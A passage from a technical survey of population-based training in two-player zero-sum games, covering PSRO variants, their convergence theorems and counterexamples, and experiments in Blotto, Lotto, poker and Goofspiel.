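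Cycles are said to become rarer among strong players, and the result offers a different explanation for this pattern. Strong agents from the same training run may play similarly, and similarity alone would make them look ranked. A table of only such agents can't show whether strength or similarity is responsible. Separating the two would require strong agents that play differently.

### What deep reinforcement learning breaks

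Most of these theorems require conditions that deep reinforcement learning does not meet.

| Result | What it assumes | What happens in deep reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Closed orbits | Infinitely small steps and exact gradients | Steps are finite, gradients come from sampled games, and optimisers rescale them |
| Average mixtures converge | The player can mix its past strategies | Averaging the weights of networks does not average their play |
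| Regret of order √T in ring games | A short list of options, each with a known payoff in every round | Nobody can list all the networks or measure every payoff |
| Optimistic methods converge | The payoff is linear in each player's mixture | The payoff is usually a complicated function of the weights |
| Hidden games cycle | Continuous time and a simple game behind the network | A suitable simple game may not be known |
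| Similar agents form hierarchies | A smooth payoff and opponents chosen independently of their traits | A small change in weights can change many decisions, and matchmaking often pairs agents by strength |

The cancellation theorem is an exception because it holds for any network. It requires only that the implementation put both rewards for one output into the same group.

Losing the average over past agents is probably the most serious problem, because the guarantees for self-play and fictitious play apply to that average, not to the latest agent. A player can recover the correct mixture by storing every past network and picking one at random for each game, or approximate it by training another network to imitate them all.

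Noise also weakens the methods that make the last agent converge. Suppose each gradient in the disc game has random error of typical size s, and the edge is far away. The extragradient method brings the agent only to a typical distance of about s from the centre. Smaller steps don't help, because both the inward pull and the effect of the noise on the squared distance shrink in proportion to η². Smaller steps do help with a fixed penalty λ, because the typical squared distance is then about ηs²/(2λ).

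## What is proved: training against a population

A training method that stores its past agents can also choose which of them to train against. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) base this choice on the payoff table.

Training against a population goes back to the double oracle method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003 for games with too many options to list. The method starts with a few options for each player and finds an equilibrium of the game restricted to those options. It then searches the full game for each player's best response to this equilibrium, adds the responses, and repeats. In a symmetric game, both players can share one list of options.

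Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the options with whole agents, usually neural networks, and used reinforcement learning to approximate the best responses. They named the result PSRO. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) divides each round into three phases:

1. Complete: play the missing pairings and fill in the payoff table.
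2. Solve: compute a mixture p of the population from the table.
3. Expand: train a new agent against p and add it to the population.

The rule in the solve phase can be almost anything, and several older methods are special cases:

| Mixture to train against | Method |
|---|---|
| All weight on the latest agent | Self-play |
| Equal weight on every agent so far | Fictitious play, or response to the uniform mixture |
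| An equilibrium of the payoff table | Double oracle, or Nash response |

### Response to the uniform mixture

Like fictitious play, this method can choose the same option several times in a row. In rock-paper-scissors, a population that starts with rock gains two or three copies of paper before it gains scissors.

The copies matter because they shift the uniform mixture towards paper. An implementation that discarded duplicates would stop at rock and paper and never find scissors, because the best response to an even mixture of those two is paper.

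Balduzzi and colleagues write that they do not understand how this method affects the gamescape (the set of result profiles that mixtures of the population can produce). The example shows that the method doesn't enlarge the gamescape in every round, because a second copy of paper adds nothing to it.

### Nash response

Nash response needs no copies. Starting from rock, it adds paper. The equilibrium of rock and paper is pure paper, so the method adds scissors next. The equilibrium of all three is the equal mixture, which no throw beats, so the method stops.

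By Proposition 6 of the 2019 paper, an agent that beats the population's equilibrium mixture always enlarges the gamescape. To prove this, let A be the payoff table, p an equilibrium of A, and a the list of the new agent's payoffs against each member of the population. The new agent's average payoff against p is a·p, which is positive by assumption.

Every point x in the old gamescape is the profile of some mixture q of the population, and x·p is q's average payoff against p. No member of the population beats p, so no mixture of members does either, and x·p is at most zero. The old gamescape therefore lies on the plane x·p = 0 or on its negative side, while the new agent's results lie on the positive side.

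For example, if the population is rock and paper, the gamescape is the line segment from (0, −1) to (1, 0), and p is (0, 1). The product x·p is the second coordinate of x, which is never positive on this segment. Scissors has the profile (−1, 1), whose second coordinate is positive, so it lies outside the gamescape.

The new agent can't be a mixture of the old ones, so it also enlarges the policy hull. But neither kind of growth necessarily lowers population exploitability, as the section on geometry showed.

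Nash response reaches an equilibrium if the game has finitely many options and the oracle finds exact best responses. If some option beats the current mixture p, the best response to p also beats p. That response can't already be in the population, because no member beats p, so the population grows. A population that starts with one of N options can grow at most N − 1 times. Once no option beats p, p is an equilibrium of the full game.

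Yao and colleagues describe this as population exploitability decreasing to zero. More exactly, exploitability never rises, though it can stay the same for many rounds.

A trained network is only an approximate best response. Training may fail to find an agent that beats p even though one exists, so the method can stop too early. If there are infinitely many possible agents, counting them gives no bound.

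### Why Nash response stops in the disc game

Suppose Nash response starts at (1, 0) in a disc of radius 1 and finds exact best responses. It adds (0, −1) and then (−1, 0). The agents (1, 0) and (−1, 0) tie, and an even mixture of them is an equilibrium with the same results as the centre of the disc. If the solver returns this equilibrium, training ends with three agents. Otherwise, the method adds (0, 1), and every equilibrium then averages to the centre.

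This is a success for someone who wants an equilibrium, but Balduzzi and colleagues treat it as a failure because they also want agents that exploit weak opponents. If a population starts with rock, paper and scissors on a circle of radius 1/2, no agent beats their equal mixture, so Nash response never finds the stronger exploiters farther from the center.

The gradients show where the training signal goes. In the disc game, training against an opponent w moves an agent in the direction of w turned a quarter turn clockwise. With rock at 0 degrees, scissors at 120 and paper at 240 on the same circle, rock's gradients are:

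| Rock trains against | Direction of gradient | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| scissors, which it beats | 30° | outward, directly away from paper |
| paper, which it loses to | 150° | inward, directly towards scissors |
| rock, which it ties with | 270° | sideways, clockwise |

The three gradients have equal length, and they add up to zero. This is the stall in Nash response.

With a step size of 0.1, rock moves 8.8% further from the centre if it trains only against scissors, and 8.5% closer if it trains only against paper. By symmetry, paper and scissors behave the same way, so training agents on their strengths, against the opponents they beat, expands the triangle, while training them on their weaknesses contracts it. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore train agents on their strengths.

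The argument against training on weaknesses is weaker for a population that keeps its old agents, because the triangle can't shrink. A rock agent that has moved slightly towards scissors lies on the triangle's edge, so adding it leaves the triangle unchanged. The argument doesn't hold for large steps, because the exact best response to paper is on the rim of the disc at 150 degrees, which is outside the triangle if the triangle started well inside the disc.

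### Rectified Nash response

Rectified Nash response starts with the same equilibrium p as Nash response, but trains a new agent from every agent that has positive weight in it, so the population may double in a round. Each new agent trains only against the opponents that its parent beats or ties with, in proportion to their weights in p. Balduzzi and colleagues call these sets of opponents niches.

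If a single agent beats all the others, it gets all the weight and the method trains only against that agent. Balduzzi and colleagues also warn that if every agent has some weakness that only a specialist can exploit, the method will fill the population with specialists whose skills don't carry over to other opponents.

Their pseudocode gives every new agent v the objective

h(v) = Σ p_j max(φ(v, w_j), 0),

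where the sum runs over the population. It counts wins in full and treats losses as zero. Proposition 7 connects this objective to effective diversity, the measure of how heavily the agents in the equilibrium beat one another. Averaging h over the population with the equilibrium weights gives

Σ p_i h(w_i) = Σ p_i p_j max(φ(w_i, w_j), 0),

which is effective diversity by definition.

A successful step can still reduce the population's effective diversity, because the proposition holds p fixed, while adding an agent changes the equilibrium. In the four-option version of rock-paper-scissors, the option that scores highest on h reduces effective diversity to zero.

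The verbal description and the formula also define different objectives. In the verbal version, the parent's results determine which opponents the new agent faces, and losses to those opponents count against it. The formula counts the new agent's wins and ignores its losses, regardless of the parent's results. Every new agent has the same objective under the formula, and only the starting points differ. An exact oracle could then return the same agent for every parent, and the separate niches would disappear.

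The two versions nearly agree for small gradient steps. A slight change to an agent does not turn a clear win into a loss, so the gradients are the same except at ties. However, the two versions can lead to different results with exact best responses.

### The missing fourth option

McAleer and colleagues used the four-option game to prove that rectified Nash response need not find an equilibrium. The fourth option beats rock, paper and scissors by 2/5 each, so it is the equilibrium by itself. They follow the verbal version with exact best responses, starting from rock:

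1. Rock ties with itself. The best response to rock is paper, which wins 1, while the fourth option wins only 2/5.
2. The equilibrium of rock and paper is pure paper, and the best response to paper is scissors.
3. The equilibrium of rock, paper and scissors is the equal mixture. Rock beats scissors and ties with rock, so its new agent trains against an even mixture of those two. Rock itself wins 1/2 against this mixture and the fourth option wins 2/5, so the best response is rock. In the same way, paper leads back to paper and scissors to scissors.

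The method has nothing new to add, so it stops. Nash response instead uses the full equal mixture, and only the fourth option beats it.

The counterexample depends on the verbal version. These are the scores in the third round:

| Candidate | Nash response | Verbal version, with rock as parent | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| paper | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| scissors | 0 | −1/2 | 1/3 |
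| fourth option | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |

Under the formula, rock gets 1 against scissors and its loss to paper counts as zero, so it averages 1/3. The fourth option has a higher average, 2/5, so it joins the population. So the algorithm, as printed, solves the game that McAleer and colleagues use to refute it.

Reducing the fourth option's winning margin from 2/5 to 3/10 restores the result. The option then scores 3/10 in every column, which is less than both 1/2 and 1/3, so both versions of rectified Nash response miss it. Nash response still finds it, as it would for any positive margin. Both rectified versions undervalue an agent that beats everyone narrowly compared with one that beats a single opponent by a lot.

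When it misses the fourth option, the rectified method fails even by the standards of Balduzzi and colleagues, who did not promise that it would find an equilibrium. They designed the method to enlarge the gamescape, and by Proposition 6 the fourth option would do that, because it beats the equal mixture. The population of three also loses to the fourth option alone by their measure of relative performance.

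One could repair this by also adding the ordinary Nash response in every round. The argument for finite convergence would then apply again, and the rectified responses could still expand the population in other directions.

### How slow Nash response can be

The limit of N − 1 additions is not reassuring if N is the number of possible policies. Lanctot and colleagues note that in rock-paper-scissors the method has to include every option, because the equilibrium uses all three. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, show that the method can have to include every option even when the equilibrium uses only one.

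In their bigger-number game, both players pick a whole number from 0 to n − 1. The higher number wins 1, or 2 if it is exactly one higher. The game is symmetric and has no strategic cycles, and the highest number is the obvious best choice. But the best response to 0 is 1, the best response to 1 is 2, and so on, so Nash response starting at 0 must add all the other numbers in turn.

The game can still have a short description. If the players choose their numbers one binary digit at a time, the number of states grows only in proportion to the number of digits. With 20 digits, the players have 1,048,576 numbers to choose from, and Nash response needs 1,048,575 additions.

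McAleer and colleagues proved that if the population lacks some options that an equilibrium uses, at least one of the missing options beats or ties the current mixture. A useful addition is therefore always available, but the best response may be a different option. In the bigger-number game, the highest number beats the current mixture by 1, but the next number beats it by 2.

These are worst cases. Zhang and Sandholm observe that in practice the double oracle method usually needs only tens or hundreds of rounds to produce strong play, even in very large games, though no theorem yet explains why.

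*Pipeline PSRO*, from the same paper by McAleer and colleagues, shortens the time the rounds take without reducing their number. It trains several agents at once, in levels. The lowest agent trains against the equilibrium of the agents that are already fixed, and each agent above it trains against the equilibrium of all the agents below it, including those still learning. When the lowest agent stops improving, it becomes fixed, the next agent becomes the lowest, and a new one starts at the top.

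Only the lowest agent still training can become fixed, and its opponents are already fixed. With an exact oracle, Pipeline PSRO therefore has the same guarantee as Nash response, and the higher agents only get a head start. Lanctot and colleagues had earlier proposed deep cognitive hierarchies, a parallel version in which every level keeps training. This version requires choosing the number of levels in advance, so it can't reach an equilibrium that needs more agents than there are levels. A late change at a low level can also disturb all the levels above it.

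### Any rule based only on the table has a bad game

*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* proves that no rule for choosing the mixture can always avoid the slow cases if it uses only the current payoff table. For every such rule, every starting option and every N, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with N options in which PSRO with exact best responses either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding all N options. This result, Theorem 3.2 in the paper, covers all the rules in the table at the start of this section.

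The proof constructs the game one option at a time, in reply to the mixtures that the rule produces. Each new option has three properties:

- It beats every option already in the population.
- It is the best response to the current mixture.
- It was not the best response to any earlier mixture, since PSRO would otherwise have added it sooner.

The rule can't account for the new option, because its mixture depends only on results among the existing ones. The three conditions can be written as a set of linear inequalities, and the researchers show that these have a solution whenever the construction needs a new option. The last option beats all the others, so it is an equilibrium, and PSRO finds it last. Nash response follows this pattern in the bigger-number game. If existing options already exploit a rule's mixtures heavily, PSRO may instead keep adding copies of those options and never reach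 the equilibrium.

Theorem 3.3 shows that the need for many additions can be due to the rule and not just the game. For any odd number S up to N, the game can have an equilibrium that uses S options, and some other rule reaches an equilibrium within S + 2 or N − 1 additions, whichever is smaller. (Apart from coincidental cases, equilibria of symmetric zero-sum games use an odd number of options.) If the equilibrium is a single option, that other rule needs at most three additions.

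An example with 100 ranked agents illustrates the difference. Each agent beats the one directly below it by 1 and those further down by 0.1, except the top agent, which beats everyone by 0.9. Starting from the bottom agent, Nash response adds the agents in order and reaches the top after 99 additions. Responding to the uniform mixture takes only two. The first addition is the second-lowest agent. The second is the top agent, because it beats an even mixture of the bottom two by 0.9, while the third-lowest agent beats that mixture by only 0.55 on average.

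Nash response enlarges the gamescape in each of its 99 rounds, but population exploitability stays at 0.9 for 97 of them because the top agent beats every mixture of the others by that amount.

The uniform mixture isn't a better rule in general, because by Theorem 3.2 there is also a game in which it takes many rounds. The fast rule in Theorem 3.3 is different for each game, and finding it requires payoffs for options outside the population. The theorems therefore don't provide a usable method, but they show that information from outside the population's payoff table can save many rounds.

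### Looking beyond the table

The mixture that Nash response plays can also get worse during training. This matters because researchers usually have to stop training on a large game long before it reaches an equilibrium. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three options. Option 2 beats option 1 by 1, option 3 beats option 2 by 2, and options 1 and 3 tie.

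A population with only option 1 has an exploitability of 1. Nash response adds option 2 and puts all the weight on it, which raises the exploitability of its mixture to 2. (These values are 2 and 4 in the paper, where exploitability is the sum of the two players' losses.) But a mixture of two thirds option 1 and one third option 2 loses at most 2/3 to any opponent, so the population has improved even though Nash response chooses the wrong mixture of it.

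Anytime double oracle fixes this by letting the opponent use any option in the full game while the player may only mix members of the population. The player's best mixture in this game is the least exploitable one available, so its exploitability is the population exploitability, which never rises. The method plays that mixture and adds a best response against it to the population.

It also reaches an equilibrium in at most as many rounds as there are options, but only if it picks a best response that isn't already in the population whenever several are equally good. For example, if the population is rock and paper, then paper and scissors do equally well against the least exploitable mixture. If the method picks paper, the population doesn't change and the method is stuck. McAleer and colleagues acknowledge that finding new responses may be difficult with reinforcement learning.

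In large games nobody can check every possible opponent, so Anytime PSRO trains a single opponent against the mixture while a second algorithm keeps shifting weight in the mixture towards members that do well against that opponent. At the end of the round the opponent joins the population. With this approximation, the exact guarantee no longer holds. *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) extends the method by training another strategy against the same opponent and adding that strategy's average over the round to the population. The average can be a randomised strategy, so in rock-paper-scissors one addition could supply much of the equilibrium.

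Choosing opponents to train against and choosing a mixture to play are separate problems. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gives each its own rule and searches for both with AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to evolve programs. If a training rule found this way uses only the payoff table, Theorem 3.2 applies to it too.

Anytime PSRO still trains against one mixture and adds whatever comes back, without checking how much the new agent helps. Global PSRO, the method in the paper that proves Theorems 3.2 and 3.3, makes this check. Each round has two phases:

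1. Exploration: take the mixture from an ordinary rule such as Nash response, add several random mixtures, and train a candidate against each.
2. Selection: estimate what the population exploitability would be after adding each candidate, and keep the candidate that gives the lowest value.

The estimate requires training an opponent against each enlarged population, as in Anytime PSRO. The winning candidate's opponent also joins the population. To limit the computation, one network produces all the candidates and another produces all the opponents, with the mixture as an extra input. The estimates can be too low, so the method also penalises candidates that get little weight in the least exploitable mixture.

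Random mixtures help because the same option is usually the best response to a range of mixtures. In the ladder of 100, the top agent is the best response to any mixture of the bottom two agents that gives the second-lowest between 10% and 89% of the weight. A random mixture falls in this range 79% of the time, and selection then picks the top agent because it brings population exploitability to zero.

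With exact oracles, Global PSRO keeps the finite convergence of Nash response. For each rule based only on the table, the paper also constructs a bad game in which Global PSRO with K mixtures per round needs at most

2 + 2S / (1 − (1 − c)^(K−1))

additions on average, or N − 1 if that is smaller. The constant c lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the game. For an equilibrium with one option, the bound approaches 4 as K grows. But with ten mixtures and c = 0.01 it is about 25, and with c = 0.001 about 225, so the promise is only as good as c.

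None of these ways of choosing a mixture would help in the bigger-number game, because the best response to any mixture is at most one higher than the largest number in it. Changing the payoff so that every win counts 1 would help, because all higher numbers would then be equally good responses to the current one. An oracle that picks among them at random would get from 0 to the highest of the 1,048,576 numbers in about 14 additions to the population on average.

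## Controlled experiments on small games

Many theorems about population methods assume exact best responses, and several concern games that researchers built to defeat a particular rule. Experiments can show how the methods perform with trained agents in other games. Balduzzi and colleagues compared self-play, response to the uniform mixture, Nash response and rectified Nash response in two games about dividing limited resources.

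### Colonel Blotto and differentiable Lotto

In the 2019 version of Colonel Blotto, each player secretly divides 10 coins among 3 areas, which allows 66 allocations. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. Cycles are easy to find. For example, (4, 3, 3) beats (6, 2, 2), which beats (5, 5, 0), which beats (4, 3, 3).

The game is small enough to analyse completely. An allocation of a, b and c coins beats ab + ac + bc of the 66 allocations. The term ab, for instance, counts the opponents with fewer than a coins in the first area and fewer than b in the second. A similar count gives the losses, and every allocation has 45 wins and losses in total:

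| Allocation | Wins | Losses | Ties (including itself) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 3) | 33 | 12 | 21 |
| (6, 2, 2) | 28 | 17 | 21 |
| (5, 5, 0) | 25 | 20 | 21 |
| (10, 0, 0) | 0 | 45 | 21 |

The rating part is 18% of the mean squared payoff if a win counts 1, a loss counts −1 and all allocations have equal weight. Blotto is therefore mostly cyclic, as Balduzzi and colleagues intended, but spreading the coins evenly does help.

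Coins come in whole numbers, so the payoff has no gradient. The experiments therefore used a reinforcement-learning algorithm, maximum a posteriori policy optimisation, as the oracle. The results cover 1,000 games.

Differentiable Lotto is a smooth game related to Blotto. Nine customers stand at random points in a square. Each agent places several servers in the plane and divides one unit of mass among them. Each customer is split among all the servers of both agents, and a server at distance d gets a share proportional to e^(−d²). With only two servers, one at the customer's position and one at distance 1, the shares would be 73% and 27%. An agent's score is the sum of its servers' shares, each multiplied by the server's mass, and its payoff is its own score minus the opponent's. An agent's servers must lie at an average distance of 1 from their centre, so it can't put them all in one place.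 The payoff changes smoothly as the servers move, so the oracle was plain gradient ascent. These results cover 500 games.

### The 2019 results

Balduzzi and colleagues allowed each method the same number of oracle calls, then compared the resulting populations by relative population performance, the average payoff that one population can guarantee against the other.

Rectified Nash response beat the other three methods in both games over a wide range of budgets. Nash response and response to the uniform mixture did about equally well, and self-play did worst.

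Self-play's last place means little, because self-play returned only its final agent while the other methods returned whole populations. In Blotto, every fixed allocation loses to some other allocation. Even (4, 3, 3) loses to 12 others, and a population that contains any of those 12 wins every game against an agent that always plays (4, 3, 3). A single agent could avoid this only by randomising its allocation.

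Balduzzi and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which self-play kept all the agents it had produced. In Lotto it still came last, but by a smaller margin. In Blotto it slightly beat both Nash response and response to the uniform mixture, a result they call surprising.

This result matters for the claim that populations fix the failures of self-play. A population can help by giving a player several agents to mix when it plays and by giving the learner several opponents to train against. Self-play with stored agents has only the first advantage, but in Blotto it matched two methods that have both. One plausible reason is that, as in the disc game, the history of self-play can contain all the agents needed for a good mixture, even if the latest agent is no better than the first.

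In Lotto, Balduzzi and colleagues also measured the area of each population's gamescape in a two-dimensional picture. The area grew under all four methods, but only rectified Nash response increased it in every round. By Proposition 6, Nash response enlarges the gamescape whenever its new agent beats the current mixture. In the rounds when the area did not grow, either the oracle found no such agent or the gamescape grew in a direction the picture does not show. A population with a larger gamescape is not necessarily stronger, as explained in the section on geometry.

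### What the design leaves out

Relative population performance compares only the populations that the methods produced, which might all share a weakness. The experiments don't measure exploitability against the full game, although this would have been easy to do in Blotto, at least for fixed allocations, because the complete table has only 2,145 different pairings.

The budget also excludes the computation needed to fill in the payoff table. A population of 100 agents has 4,950 pairings, and Nash response needs their results to choose its next opponents, while self-play needs none of them during training. Balduzzi and colleagues left this computation out because their populations were small, and they note that its importance depends on the game.

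Balduzzi and colleagues write that a general algorithm should at least work in both purely additive and purely cyclic games, but their experiments test only the cyclic case. Neither game was chosen for having a strong additive component. In a mostly additive game, where ratings explain most results, self-play should do well, and training against a large set of old agents could waste effort on opponents that the learner already beats.

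### A stall in Kuhn poker

*A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* re-tested rectified Nash response in Kuhn poker, which has three cards and one round of betting, and in the larger Leduc poker. The oracle found exact best responses by searching the whole game. The researchers compared methods at equal population sizes instead of equal numbers of iterations, because rectified Nash response can add several agents per iteration.

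In Kuhn poker, ordinary Nash response brought exploitability close to zero, and response to the uniform mixture did so more slowly. Rectified Nash response hardly changed exploitability. Its populations contained only five distinct policies, including the two random policies the players started with.

The researchers traced the problem to the first few rounds. Each player started with a random policy and added a best response to the other's. The first player's average winnings, in chips per hand, were then:

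| First player's policy | Against the random policy | Against the second player's best response |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.10 | −0.43 |
| Best response | 0.49 | −0.18 |

The second player's new policy beats both of the first player's policies. Under the rectified rule, the first player may train only against opponents it beats or ties, so it trains against the random policy again and gets the same best response. The second player finds one more policy and then repeats itself too.

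The researchers stress that Balduzzi and colleagues designed the method for symmetric games, and that these versions of poker are not symmetric. Neither player in a symmetric game has a built-in disadvantage, but the first player in Kuhn poker loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand when both sides play perfectly. Even a perfect first player therefore loses on average to a perfect second player, so the rule would prevent it from training against the opponents it most needs to study.

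The researchers normally estimated each entry of the payoff table from 100 simulated games. When they used only about 10, rectified Nash response escaped the loop in a few runs and reached low exploitability, presumably because the noisier estimates changed which opponents it trained against.

### Re-tests in symmetric games

McAleer and colleagues removed the asymmetry by generating symmetric games with 60 options. They drew each payoff above the diagonal at random between −1 and 1 and set the matching entry below the diagonal to its negative. They computed best responses exactly, but each learner moved only part of the way towards its best response at each step.

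These random games should suit a method designed for cycles, such as rectified Nash response, because the rating part is small. With n options, it is on average about 2/n of the mean squared payoff, which is 3% for 60 options. Yet rectified Nash response rarely came close to an equilibrium. Pipeline PSRO, the researchers' own parallel version of Nash response, came close in every experiment. It also did at least as well as every other method tested, including self-play, with 15 to 120 options and 4 to 16 parallel workers. Each setting used five random games.

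The comparison with self-play is less informative than the one with rectified Nash response. McAleer and colleagues plot exploitability over time, and Pipeline PSRO has several workers training at once while their version of self-play has one. Rectified Nash response also trains in parallel, so comparing it with Pipeline PSRO is fairer.

In a symmetric version of Leduc poker, each parallel method was run three times with three workers. Pipeline PSRO reached an exploitability of 0.4 almost twice as fast as a simpler method that trains all the workers against the same Nash mixture. Rectified Nash response never reached a low exploitability, so unequal seats can't fully explain its poor results in poker.

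They also ran Pipeline PSRO on Barrage Stratego, which is far too large for exact measurements. After 820,000 games of training, it won an average of 71% of its games against the existing programs. This shows that the method can produce strong play, but not whether self-play with the same resources would have done as well.

Yao and colleagues tested rectified Nash response in several more games. One has seven smooth hills in the plane, and each strategy is a point that puts more weight on the hills nearest to it. A good player has to cover all seven hills and stay near the centre. Nash response and rectified Nash response both got stuck before exploring every hill, while Yao and colleagues' own policy-hull method reached all seven.

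Their other main test was Goofspiel, a card game in which players make secret bids for a series of prizes. Every player who bids predictably has a simple counter-strategy. With eight cards, the game was too large for them to calculate exploitability after every round, so they played the methods' final mixtures against one another:

| Win rate of | vs Nash response | vs rectified Nash response | vs Pipeline PSRO | vs policy-hull method |
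|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash response | – | 61.3% | 46.9% | 42.2% |
| Rectified Nash response | 38.7% | – | 41.2% | 35.8% |
| Pipeline PSRO | 53.1% | 58.8% | – | 37.0% |
| Policy-hull method | 57.8% | 64.2% | 63.0% | – |

Rectified Nash response lost to all three of the others, including the ordinary Nash response that it had beaten in 2019.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from researchers using different measures. The 2019 analysis used relative population performance, while the tests in poker and random games used exploitability, and a population can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

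In the version of rock-paper-scissors where rock beats scissors by 1, scissors beats paper by 0.5 and paper beats rock by 0.2, a population containing only scissors has better relative performance than one containing only paper, because it wins by 0.5. But the scissors population is also more exploitable, since it loses 1 to rock, while paper loses only 0.5 to scissors. The population produced by rectified Nash response could similarly have beaten the others in Blotto and Lotto while being exploitable by an opponent that none of them contained.

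The Goofspiel results also come from populations playing each other, but they are consistent with this explanation because each method had to commit to its own final mixture. Relative population performance instead lets each player choose a mixture after seeing both populations, which can reverse the result. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, suppose one population contains rock and paper and the other contains only scissors. The equilibrium between rock and paper is pure paper, so a player who commits to it loses every game. Under relative population performance, the same population wins every game because its player can choose rock.

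The 2019 measure therefore gives credit for any useful agent in the population, even one that has zero probability in the population's own equilibrium. This suits Balduzzi and colleagues, who wanted a collection of good exploiters. The measure is less suitable for someone facing an unknown opponent, because it assumes that the player already knows which agents the opponent has.

The oracle probably matters too. Gradient ascent in Lotto changes an agent gradually, and the disc game shows how gradual training on an agent's strengths can push a population outwards. An exact best response can return a policy that the population already has, as it did in Kuhn poker. Both *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* and McAleer and colleagues also describe the verbal version of the method, so their results may not apply to the printed formula.

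Even allowing for these differences, rectified Nash response's poor results in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and random games count against using it to find an equilibrium. Whether it is useful for exploiting weak opponents is still an open question, because none of the re-tests measured that directly.

### Population methods on equal budgets

*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* compares the other population methods more carefully. Every method gets the same number of steps in the game, including the steps it uses to estimate the payoff table. The largest test is Goofspiel with 13 cards. The table gives a selection of the results, averaged over four runs. The numbers are estimates of population exploitability, so lower is better.

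| Method | 19.2 million steps | 76.8 million | 153.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| Nash response | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| Nash response with diversity reward | 0.670 | 0.335 | 0.211 |
| Response to uniform mixture | 0.500 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
| Response to uniform mixture with diversity reward | 0.554 | 0.281 | 0.149 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
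| NeuPL with Nash mixture | 0.337 | 0.225 | 0.142 |

Global PSRO trains several candidates in each round and keeps the one that should lower population exploitability most. NeuPL stores the whole population in one network, so new agents can reuse what earlier ones learned. The diversity reward comes from Yao and colleagues.

The estimates contain a fair amount of error. Adding agents can't raise a population's true exploitability, yet the estimate for response to the uniform mixture rises from 0.200 to 0.254 between 115.2 and 134.4 million steps. Differences of about 0.05 or less therefore mean little. Global PSRO's final lead over the next-best method, a different version of NeuPL that ends at 0.132, is larger than that.

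Nash response and response to the uniform mixture stay close in performance, and the lead switches between them several times. This agrees with the 2019 result that the two perform about equally well. Computing an equilibrium of the payoff table therefore gave no clear advantage over training against every past agent equally often.

The diversity reward had mixed results when the researchers combined it with four different rules for choosing opponents. After 19.2 million steps, it had raised the population's estimated exploitability under all four. By the end, it had lowered the estimate under every rule except Nash response, where it gave no benefit at any reported budget. Only the improvement for the uniform mixture, from 0.230 to 0.149, is well outside the visible error. NeuPL's shared network was more reliable, lowering the estimate under all four rules at both the smallest and the largest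 budget.

Further tests on four smaller games show where Global PSRO's advantage comes from. Performance dropped most when the method trained only one candidate per round or picked among several at random. Replacing its estimates of population exploitability with exact values, without counting them against the budget, helped only modestly. In Kuhn poker, ordinary Nash response was sometimes slightly better, because a small population soon covers most of such a small game.

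The settings also show roughly how much computation was left out of the 2019 budget by not counting the payoff table. In 13-card Goofspiel, training an ordinary best response takes 2.4 million steps, and estimating its payoffs takes 120,000, or 5% as many. The omission would therefore matter little when agents take many steps to train. It could matter much more in a game like Lotto, where an oracle call may be only a short run of gradient ascent.

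### Self-play against population methods

The Goofspiel comparison omits self-play, so it shows which population methods work best but not whether a population is necessary. *GARIP* (2026) includes self-play, in Kuhn poker between small neural networks. Over ten runs, the average strategy from ordinary self-play had an exploitability of 0.373, compared with 0.043 for fictitious play with exact best responses. Even averaging over training did not bring self-play near an equilibrium.

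The methods in this comparison use different amounts of computation. An exact best response solves the whole game against a fixed opponent, whereas ordinary self-play takes only a gradient step. Part of the gap may therefore be due to the stronger oracle and not to training against past strategies. The 2019 comparison with stored agents was fairer in this respect because every method had the same number of oracle calls.

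*GARIP* describes a method of the same name that trains a single learner, using a running average as a moving reference point. In rock-paper-scissors, ordinary self-play circles near the boundary, while the modified learner spirals into the equilibrium. The method also had the lowest exploitability of those tested on random matrix games. So in small games a learner can converge without a stored population or a payoff table, although the running average still carries some information about the past.

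## Payoff tables measured from real games

Cycles dominate Blotto and Lotto, but how much they matter in the games people play depends on how common cycles are in those games and how strong the agents in the cycles are.

Czarnecki and colleagues proposed the spinning-top hypothesis. They argue that people enjoy a game only if it has two features. Players who practice must come to beat beginners reliably, and the game must allow different styles that do well against some opponents and badly against others, as openings do in chess. The first feature requires a large rating part and the second produces cycles. They expect the shape to be narrow at the upper end, because style should matter less as players improve, and narrow at the lower end, because few strategies should lose to nearly everyone. Most of the cycling would then be among mediocre players.

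### Nash clustering

Testing this requires a way to sort agents by strength that still works when there are cycles. Nash clustering does so in three steps:

1. Find the Nash equilibrium of the payoff table, taking the most evenly spread one if there are several.
2. Put the agents that the equilibrium uses into the first cluster.
3. Remove them from the table and repeat until no agents are left.

A small example has five agents: one each for rock, paper and scissors, a fourth that beats those three every time, and a fifth that resigns every game. The equilibrium consists of the fourth agent alone, so that agent forms the first cluster. Among the remaining four, the equilibrium mixes rock, paper and scissors equally, so these three form the second cluster. The agent that resigns forms the third. The cluster sizes are 1, 3 and 1, which widen and then narrow like a spinning top.

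An earlier cluster never loses to a later one in relative population performance, because no agent still in the table when a cluster forms can beat that cluster's equilibrium mixture.

Cluster size is only a rough measure of cycling. If there are no ties, a cluster with more than one agent must contain a cycle, because each member averages zero against the mixture and so must beat some members and lose to others. But two agents that tie with each other and beat everyone else share a cluster without any cycle. In the full game of tic-tac-toe, the first cluster would contain every perfect player, though none of them beats another. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the most evenly spread equilibrium may make the top clusters larger than necessary.

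### Cycles of length 2^1000

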